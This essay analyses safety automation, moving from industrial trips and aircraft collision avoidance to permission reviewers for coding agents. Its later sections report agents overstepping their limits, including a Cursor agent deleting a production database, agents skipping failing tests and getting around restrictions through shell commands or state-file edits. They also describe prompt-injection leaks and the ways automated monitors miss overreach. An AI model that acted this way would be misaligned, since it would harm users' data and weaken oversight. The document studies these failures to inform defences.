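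People can approve hazardous work without knowing the danger. In 2011, five workers at a refinery in Pembrokeshire were emptying a tank into a vacuum tanker when the tank exploded. Four died, and the blast threw the tank's five-tonne roof 55 metres into a butane storage sphere. IMCA's *UK HSE prosecution following 2011 fatal explosion in oil refinery* (2019) lists "work authorisation" among the industry safety rules relevant to the accident. Authorisation protects workers from flammable vapour only if someone has checked the tank for it.

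Workers also need authorisation under another rule on the same list, "Bypassing safety controls". A technician may need to bypass a trip to test its sensor without shutting down the plant, or to start a pump that a low-flow trip might otherwise prevent from starting. IEC 61511 allows the plant to keep running with a trip bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures provide enough protection in the meantime. For example, a second operator might watch the temperature with a hand on the feed valve until the test is over.

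Management by exception would work badly for bypasses, because disabling a trip doesn't immediately change how the reactor runs or any of its readings. The first visible sign that somebody left the trip disabled may be the accident it was meant to prevent, so the supervisor has to intervene before the bypass starts.

### Taking the controls from a fighter pilot

Aircraft automation can go beyond stopping a machine and take control from the pilot, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does in fighters. *Point of Recovery* (Shapiro, 2016), an article for the US Air Force, describes a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than 8 G, or eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor radioed "Two recover". With less than four seconds left before impact, the system rolled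 the aircraft upright and pulled it into a 5-G climb.

The system continually predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system flies the recovery and then hands back control. It does this without the pilot's consent, which an unconscious or disoriented pilot might be unable to give.

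Auto GCAS was designed to meet three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system runs on every flight, and very few flights need it. An unnecessary 5-G climb could cause a crash if another jet were flying in close formation above. Pilots would also dislike a system that interrupted low-level training. They often ignore or disable terrain warnings that sound too frequently, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the US aviation regulator of how to bring the technology to light aircraft.

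The main way to avoid these nuisance activations is to wait, because the later the system acts, the fewer harmless manoeuvres will trigger it. How late it can act depends on how hard the aircraft can pull up. Level flight takes 1 G, so a 5-G recovery leaves 4 G to bend the aircraft's path upwards, while a 2-G recovery leaves 1 G. From the same shallow dive, the 2-G recovery loses about four times as much height and must start earlier. This matters for light aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 G. However, LeClair and colleagues report that a light aircraft may need less force than engineers had thought if the system can choose between several escape routes, such as turning away from a hill.

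They tested an experimental version on 53 flights. It avoided the terrain when pilots recreated real accidents, and it caused few nuisance activations, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in the software. They write that every safety system has some chance of causing harm, and that regulators should weigh this against the deaths the system would prevent. They insist that the pilot must be able to disconnect the system and take over immediately.

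The fighter system's record is good. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, though that cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in 550. In service, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and counting a save requires a judgment that the pilot would not have recovered. The cockpit recording made that clear in the student's case.

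The Air Force could have had this protection much earlier. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the programme was halted on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that these data lacked flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from them. After adding the hours, he could see that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

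### Advisories that pilots must follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners tracks nearby aircraft and, when it predicts a collision, issues a resolution advisory to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have the system, it coordinates their advisories so that they don't climb into each other. For a long time, TCAS relied on pilots to carry out its advisories.

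That coordination fails if one crew follows the advisory and the other obeys a controller. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when a controller told an airliner to descend while its TCAS was issuing an advisory to climb. The crew descended, and so did the crew of a cargo jet following its own advisory. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) explains that crews had reacted inconsistently because there was no clear, shared procedure, so aviation authorities decided that advisories would take precedence over controllers' instructions. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now instructs pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

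Here the software decides and the pilot is expected to carry out the decision, which is close to the opposite of management by consent. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined how well pilots complied, using a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. It analysed 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

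By the standard method, pilots had followed 37.9% of them correctly after eight seconds. But an aircraft needs time to change direction. If it is descending at 1,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues a climb instruction, the standard method requires a climb of at least 1,200 feet per minute eight seconds later. Michalski and Drozdowski's alternative method allows for five seconds of reaction time, three seconds of normal acceleration and error in the radar, so it requires a climb of only about 150 feet per minute at that point.

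Under this fairer test, compliance at eight seconds rose to 55.0%, and another 31.4% of pilots were moving in the right direction but too slowly. At 12 seconds, the two methods gave roughly the same compliance, 55.1% and 53.7%. For advisories to climb or descend, which demand the largest change, compliance never exceeded 33% by either method. Under the alternative method, around 5% of pilots went the wrong way in response to those advisories.

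The study did not look into why, but lack of practice may be one reason. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, calculated that an advisory occurs once in 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. About two-thirds of advisories are instructions to level off, and these often occur when controllers have already separated the aircraft correctly but both are climbing or descending fast. Pilots who can see that the other aircraft will level off in time may not take the advisory seriously. Even so, correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft.

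Airbus has therefore introduced a function in which the autopilot, if already engaged, flies the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it and informs air traffic control. A validation study for the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research programme, modelled such responses and found that they significantly improved safety whatever share of pilots complied, as long as the responses began within four seconds. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* (2022), 33% of A330s and 31% of the A320 family had the function as of September 2021.

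The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, accepted automatic collision avoidance with conditions. In *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014), it asked that such a system warn the pilot before changing the flight path, let the pilot disengage it at any time, and stay inactive below 1,500 feet, where ordinary take-offs and landings could set it off.

### Protective actions and the removal of protection

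A trip, an automatic pull-up and a TCAS climb are protective actions, which move a system towards a known safe state. Plants and aircraft let automation take these actions without human approval, yet plants require authorisation to disable a trip, even for an hour. The difference makes sense if we compare taking a protective action by mistake with disabling one by mistake.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the cost of the accident and C the cost of acting when there was no danger. If the protective action works, it is worth taking when:

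p × H > (1 − p) × C

If an explosion would cost £50 million and an unnecessary shutdown £200,000, the plant should shut down whenever the chance of an explosion exceeds 0.4%, or one in 250. This policy would be right even if nearly all the shutdowns were unnecessary. If each shutdown had to wait for an operator's approval, it would come too late to help.

The same formula explains why the fighter system acts so late. An unnecessary pull-up might cause a fatal crash, so C is much closer to H, and the system should act only when a crash is otherwise nearly certain. An action that its designers call protective should run without approval only if mistaken activations are rare or do little harm.

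Waiting for permission to remove a protection, by contrast, usually does less harm than removing it unwisely. While a technician waits for permission to bypass a trip, the trip still works, and the usual result is a late test. An unwise bypass exposes the plant for as long as it lasts, and nobody may notice.

Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,715 airline flights, 1.4% of the total, with the collision-avoidance system TCAS not operating. Operators may usually fly without it for up to ten days while they arrange repairs, or three days in German airspace, but 14 aircraft reported it out of service on all 14 days. Another 696 flights had TCAS in a mode that warns of traffic but never issues instructions to avoid it. They believe most of these crews selected that mode by mistake, and a crew may not notice the error because the traffic display looks normal. The repair allowance and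 the mode switch are both reasonable, but someone needs to check that the protection is restored after either is used.

Coding agents remove protections too, often with small edits. Suppose a failing test blocks the engineer's release, and the agent marks the test "skip", a one-line change she could undo in seconds. If she has turned on automatic acceptance of edits, the change goes through without a prompt, and every later release runs without that test. The change should need her consent because it removes a safeguard, even though its size and the ease of undoing it suggest that it is safe to leave to the agent. The same applies when an agent silences an alert, deletes a backup, turns off a database's protection against deletion or widens its own permissions.

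She may well agree, since tests do become obsolete. As with a bypass in a plant, she could approve the skip for a week and name another check to run in the meantime. The agent would not need her approval to tighten safeguards, for example by adding a test or giving up access it no longer needs, because a mistake there would usually take up only a little of her time.

### When stopping is not safe

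Software complicates this rule because stopping is not always protective. Suppose an agent is releasing a new version of a program to 20 servers. The old version reads customers' addresses from the old column, and the new version uses the new table. Either version would work if it ran on all 20 servers, but after ten have been updated, a monitor detects a rise in errors and stops the release. If a customer then changes her address through an updated server, that server saves it in the new table, while the other ten servers keep sending her mail to the old address.

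Plants avoid this problem by designing the shutdown in advance. The reactor's trip closes the feed valve and opens the cooling valve. Cutting all power would be simpler, but it would stop the cooling pump while the reactor was still hot. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so Auto GCAS ends with a climb. Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, has to continue to a runway because a plane with an incapacitated pilot will eventually run out of fuel. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) relays a report of its first real use, in Colorado, where it activated automatically after the pilots reported losing cabin pressure.

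Developers can design safe stopping points too. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which either completes or, if interrupted, leaves the data unchanged. For the release, developers could have both versions write every address to both places until all 20 servers have changed over. This would let a monitor stop the release at any point without mixing up the data. The team should test this by interrupting the release on a test system after 1, 10 and 19 servers have changed over, and checking the addresses each time.

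If an operation has no safe stopping point, a monitor that stops it automatically may do more harm than the fault it detected. The supervisor therefore has to approve the operation before it starts, along with a plan for finishing or reversing it.

Some services also have no harmless "off" state. Software that suspects an intruder might shut down a hospital's login system, which would protect patients' records but also prevent doctors from reading them. Here C may be as large as H, and the safe state depends on what the doctors can do without the records. The hospital can authorize the software in advance to block a single suspicious account without asking, but a person should decide whether to lock everyone out.

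## Automated reviewers in place of the person

Nobody can list in advance every command that a coding agent might run, so someone or something has to judge the commands that no rule covers. In August 2026, Anthropic changed who does this by making auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in this mode a second model "reviews actions instead of you". The user hears only about problems that the agent and the reviewer can't resolve. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) adds that sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

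This is management by consent for the agent, whose command waits until the reviewer allows it, but management by exception for the person, because the work continues even if the engineer goes to lunch without answering anything. Taylor's assistant only marked the unusual results for the factory manager, while the automated reviewer also decides what to do about them, and the person never sees most of its decisions.

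### How an action gets past the reviewer

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic sorts them into three groups:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later through version control.
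3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the starting of subagents.

Auto mode ignores permission rules that would let the agent run any code. If the engineer once allowed all Python commands to avoid interruptions, a migration written in Python will still go to the reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

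Some actions in the second group deserve more attention. For example, when the agent marks a failing test "skip", it edits a file inside the project, so the change goes through unreviewed. Version control keeps the old line, but somebody still has to notice the change.

A fast filter first checks each action in the third group. It gives only a yes or no and is instructed to block when uncertain. If it flags the action, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions clear the filter, so the slower reasoning adds little overhead.

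The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletion, sending private data outside, disabling logs and bypassing review on shared systems. It then checks a short list of exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Users can add rules and name the services they trust. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the agent is working in.

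The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. It doesn't read the explanations because the agent might use them to persuade it that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". It doesn't read the results because an attacker can plant instructions in a file or web page to hijack the agent (prompt injection). A separate check scans the results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

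This makes the reviewer harder to manipulate, but it often can't determine what a command will affect. When the engineer's agent tries to run `make test`, the reviewer doesn't get the contents of her colleague's script or the setting that points to the production database. It would probably allow the command, as she did. By August, Anthropic was giving the reviewer a few facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

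Subagents need an extra check because they receive their instructions from the main agent rather than the user. A reviewer that saw only the subagent's session would mistake those instructions for the user's and conclude that the user had authorised everything. Claude Code therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent finishes.

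When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is running unattended. These limits count only blocks, so harmful actions that the reviewer allows never trigger them. The engineer hears about the actions the reviewer blocks, but nothing alerts her to the harmful ones it allows.

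### Codex reviews what leaves the sandbox

Codex has a similar feature, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the user is the default reviewer and has to choose the automated one. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a single flag, added in August, that hands approvals to the automated reviewer.

The two products differ mainly in how they select actions for review. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond these limits, and calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

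| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Safe tools, edits inside the project, narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages and tool calls, with a few added facts | User messages, tool calls and their results, and the agent's visible messages |
| Can it investigate? | No, it judges what it receives | Yes, with read-only checks, though it rarely does |
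| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| At the limit | The user approves actions again | The turn ends |

A sandbox can expose what a command with a harmless name actually does. If `make test` tries to reach a production database on another machine, a sandbox without network access will stop it. The agent must then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and the reviewer can see that a test suite needs the network, which is odd.

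*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

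### How often the reviewers are wrong

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode in March 2026, with and without the reasoning stage:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Tested on | 10,000 real tool calls | 52 real cases | 1,000 synthetic cases |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the filter has flagged. It therefore reduces false blocks but can't catch anything the filter missed.

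Suppose 1,000 actions reach the reviewer and 10 of them are overreach. The filter flags about 84 of the 990 harmless actions and nine of the 10 harmful ones. The reasoning stage then releases about 80 of the 84, along with one of the nine. Together, the two stages block four harmless actions and let an average of 1.7 harmful ones run. The filter alone would let fewer than one harmful action run, but it would block about one in every 11 actions.

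If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer still makes about four false blocks per 1,000 actions, and only about one block in six is correct. Most false blocks do little harm, because the agent tries something else, but they make it hard to judge the reviewer by how often it blocks an action. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 21% of sixty-action sessions would include a block even if the agent never did anything wrong.

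The false-block rate is fairly precise because it comes from 10,000 calls. The 17% miss rate is less precise because it comes from only 52 cases, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, so if a company's agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year, the reviewer might miss anywhere from about 90 to 300. Adding the reasoning stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, a difference of about five actions in this sample. In a later test, the reviewer missed 11% of 1,053 planted commands, which falls within the interval.

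Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If that overreach is also harder for models to detect, the true miss rate is higher. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the 6.6% probably makes the filter look better than it is.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of overreach, but their cases were synthetic, so the result doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's reviewer. They also found that it approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. That makes the reviewer convenient, but users approve nearly everything, so some of the 0.9% it didn't approve may be requests they should have refused.

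### What flagged sessions can show

Tests on collected cases don't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary work. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring this. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on how severe the action was. A severity of 0 was a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. "Serious" means a severity of 7 or more, but Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

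Because the sample contains only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions those systems flagged. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and the systems flagged 24 in each that contained serious unrequested harm, without missing any. If they also flagged 976 harmless sessions in auto mode but only 357 with manual approval, the rates would be 2.4% for auto mode and 6.3% for manual approval, although the two modes were equally dangerous. That could happen if sessions in auto mode run longer and trigger more minor alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, or how many there were in total.

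The grading may also favour auto mode. The harmful actions that get past an automated reviewer are often ones it has misclassified as requested by the user. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will leave those actions out of the 2.4%. A person who approves by reflex lets through all kinds of harm, including harm that a model can easily identify as unrequested. Grading a few hundred sessions by hand would show how large this effect is, but Anthropic doesn't mention doing this.

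The comparison is evidence against the fear that replacing the person with an automated reviewer would make serious damage common, since such damage would probably have shown up among the flagged sessions. But it can't establish that auto mode cuts harm by more than half. To test that, Anthropic would have to assign users to the two modes at random and examine all their sessions or a random sample.

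### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified an action as dangerous, such as a deletion or a force-push (a command that overwrites the history of a shared codebase), but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. A user who writes "clean up the PR", for example, wants a tidier pull request and hasn't mentioned force-pushing. The reviewer can also treat approval of one action as approval of the next similar one.

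Suppose the engineer tells her agent to "finish the email migration and tidy up afterwards", meaning that it should remove its temporary files, but the agent issues a command to delete the old column. The reviewer may well treat "tidy up afterwards" as authorisation for the deletion. Unlike a plant's permit to work, the phrase doesn't specify the job, the place or the hours.

Anthropic tried a reviewer that read only the tool calls, so that it couldn't misread the user's messages. It caught more overreach than any other version, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic also tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each new wording outweighed the benefits. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published when the feature launched, warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous.

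Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and clean up files or branches. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the reviewer because they were edits inside the project. For example, when the usual clean-up command wasn't available, agents got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The reviewer also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did examine, and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions.

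These figures show that the miss rate depends heavily on how the user words the task. They don't contradict the 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose requests whose limits were unclear, and most requests are easier.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's 93% and Qwen Code's 80%. The Codex and Qwen Code reviewers blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones, although differences that small could be chance. Claude Code's 54% comes from just 24 actions, so it is too uncertain to count as an improvement on April's result. When its reviewer checked the same 24 actions three times, it approved 13, 10 and 16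 of them.

In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent included a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved. The answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the request didn't state this limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor anything else the agent had read.

These count as the reviewer's errors, even though they are partly errors in the request, because the person who wrote the request would often have caught them. An automated reviewer can compare an action only with what she wrote, whereas she can compare it with what she wants. This is the best reason to ask her, provided that she reads the question.

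She can also write more. Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, such as a statement that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a named user and a named component. Then they put the same actions to the reviewers again:

| | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
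|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stronger models did not produce a comparable improvement. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach when they used a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer at the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On another set of tasks, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions with the stronger model, up from 23.

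The experiment also bears on whether a reviewer should read the results of tool calls, as Codex's does and Claude Code's does not. Across a range of models using the same review procedure, adding the results didn't help when the request left out the limits: misses went from 58% to 62%. When the request stated the limits, adding the results cut misses from 9% to 2%. A reviewer that sees only a job's ID number can't tell who owns the job, but knowing the owner helps only if there is a rule about owners. This may explain why Anthropic found no benefit from including tool results. But Yang and colleagues didn't plant hostile instructions in the results, so they measured the benefit of reading them but not the risk.

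Clear limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating those limits, none of them attempted anything out of scope, so the reviewers had nothing to catch. Claude Code reached the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%.

Real users won't do as well, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, which made them complete. The engineer who forgets that the billing software reads the old column will also forget to protect it in her request. Even when the limits were complete, the reviewer didn't always enforce them. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. This is a poor way to enforce a user's limits, though it might be a sensible way to judge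 risk.

### Shared errors, hidden reasons and lost control

The agent and its reviewer are often similar models, so both may misread an instruction in the same way. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model for both jobs. Trębacz and colleagues reply that the jobs differ. An agent under pressure to finish its task may treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Claude Code does, also helps, but both models still read the same ambiguous sentence from the user.

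Anthropic's 17% already includes this overlap, because the 52 cases were mistakes its own models made in real sessions. The overlap matters more when adding a second reviewer. If two reviewers each missed 17% of overreach, together they would miss only about 3% if their errors were independent, but nearly 17% if they interpreted requests like "tidy up" the same way. A human reviewer wouldn't necessarily be independent either, since Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands as the automated reviewer.

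Attackers could look for weaknesses that the two models share. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without it. In the same evaluation, 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues themselves found cases in which Auto-review could be misled, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. They also do not expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model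 could make a harmful request look benign or do its damage inside the sandbox.

The objection that these reviewers are opaque is harder to answer. Users can read the rules both reviewers follow, and the agent receives a reason for each block. But the harm comes from actions the reviewer allows, and Claude Code's fast filter allows most of them with a single word and no reasoning. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain 10 of the 17 misses that remained in one Codex run, because they had no complete record of the reviewer's reasons. A team could partly compensate by reading a random sample of allowed actions every week, which would also let it estimate the miss rate for its own work.

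Automated review also takes some decisions away from the user. Yan points out that the model decides every case the user has not specified. It can sometimes overrule her, too. Claude Code's reviewer has instructions never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Codex, a user can approve a blocked action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

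The user can still write her own rules and switch modes, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a shared project's settings file can't put her into auto mode. Handing a decision back to her doesn't always protect her, either. In Yan's experiment, participants approved 46% of the overreach that the model referred to them. Feeling in control also isn't much of a guide to safety, because the group that wrote standing rules felt about as much in control as the others but blocked the least overreach.

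Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The engineer can do so and still use auto mode for everything else, because Claude Code applies her permission rules before it consults the reviewer. Her rule for production migrations will still stop the agent until she approves, but it won't stop `make test`, because nothing in that command refers to a migration or the production database.

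## Sandboxes, checkpoints and undo

The engineer can protect the customer data from commands her rules miss by denying the agent access to the production database. She can also make damage recoverable, for instance by keeping a copy of the customer table that the agent can't touch. Either measure can justify moving an action from consent to exception. Limiting the agent's access reduces the harm an unsupervised mistake can do, and a safe copy extends the time to harm from seconds to however long the copy lasts.

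### Limiting what the agent can reach

According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets shell commands write only inside the folder where the agent is working and connect only to approved internet domains. The operating system applies these limits to every program a command starts, including scripts called indirectly by other programs. In one mode, commands that stay inside the sandbox run without a prompt, and those that need more access go through the usual permission process. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%. According to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the Cursor code editor also runs sandboxed commands automatically but denies them network access.

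A sandbox can block a harmful action even when the user has authorised it. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude Code to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer checking for the user's consent would have found it, but blocking access to the file or the address would have prevented the leak.

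A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. The agent can still delete the project's own files, and by default its commands can read most other files on the computer, so it may be able to leak them through a single approved domain. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file, containing hidden instructions and an attacker's account key, made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the session's own.

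When sandboxed commands run automatically, Claude Code applies "ask" rules only to commands that leave the sandbox. If the engineer has approved the production database's address, a migration could run without a prompt despite her "ask" rule. A rule forbidding the migration would still block it. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without sandboxing.

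Narrow credentials limit what the agent can do to services outside the sandbox. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes how a broad credential led to data loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, Crane's car rental software company. An agent running in Cursor was working on a test version of the system when it hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file. Although the token was created for managing web domains, it also let the agent delete the production database, which took nine seconds.

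Crane blames the hosting company, Railway, for issuing tokens with unlimited powers. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A token restricted to the test environment would have saved the database. But the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists are restricted by where they work, not by what they can do there, so none could have been limited to managing domains.

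A company can also keep the real credential away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the web version of Claude Code gives the agent a limited credential for git, the version control system. A program outside the sandbox checks each request, for example to confirm that it changes only the agreed branch, and then adds the real credential. The engineer could similarly give her agent read-only access to production. The agent could then count the addresses but not delete them, though it could still leak them.

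### Version control, checkpoints and delayed deletion

Git keeps every version of a file that somebody has committed, meaning saved to the project's history. It doesn't keep changes made since the last commit, files outside the project, or files it is told to ignore, which are often large or secret. The history sits in an ordinary folder called `.git`, which an agent can delete. By default, the code editor Zed blocks its agent's sandboxed commands from writing there. A copy of the history on a server also helps, but Anthropic has recorded an agent deleting branches from a server after misreading an instruction, so the agent's credential shouldn't allow it to delete branches.

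Claude Code saves a file checkpoint before each user request, so the user can rewind changes that were never committed to git. According to Anthropic's documentation, checkpoints record only changes made with Claude Code's own editing tools. Rewinding won't restore a folder that the agent deleted with a shell command, and it won't reverse most edits by subagents. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the last 100 checkpoints in a session and normally deletes them after about 30 days.

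With delayed deletion, a service hides the data but keeps it for a fixed period. Railway already waited 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but it deleted the volume immediately when a program made the request, as PocketOS's agent did. The volume's backups were stored in the same volume and appeared to have been deleted with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Railway eventually recovered it, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports, and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

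The checkpoints and Railway's delay each covered the route their designers expected but missed another route to the same result. Before relying on an undo feature, the engineer should test it with the commands her agent uses.

### A filesystem that holds changes back

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines how often such protections fall short and proposes putting them in the filesystem, which every command has to go through. It draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

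Failures of user review, mostly automatic approval, played a part in 105 reports, and failures of rules, filters and sandboxes in 147. In 77 of those 147, the agent could use a shell command to get around a restriction on the built-in tools, for instance by deleting a file that the file-editing tool would have protected. Among cases where the report showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Permanent loss is probably less common in ordinary use, because people rarely report a mistake they undid in seconds.

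The proposed filesystem, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the user's real files:

1. The agent runs a command without asking, and YoloFS stores any changes separately, leaving the real files alone.
2. If the command tries to open a file that the user has not yet made a decision about, such as a private key, YoloFS pauses it and asks. It does this even for reading, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret.
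3. When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes and either applies or discards them. The agent can't do this itself.

Most commands therefore run under management by exception, but applying their results requires the supervisor's consent. This removes the main drawback of a checkpoint, because she sees how the agent's actions would change her files while she can still prevent any damage.

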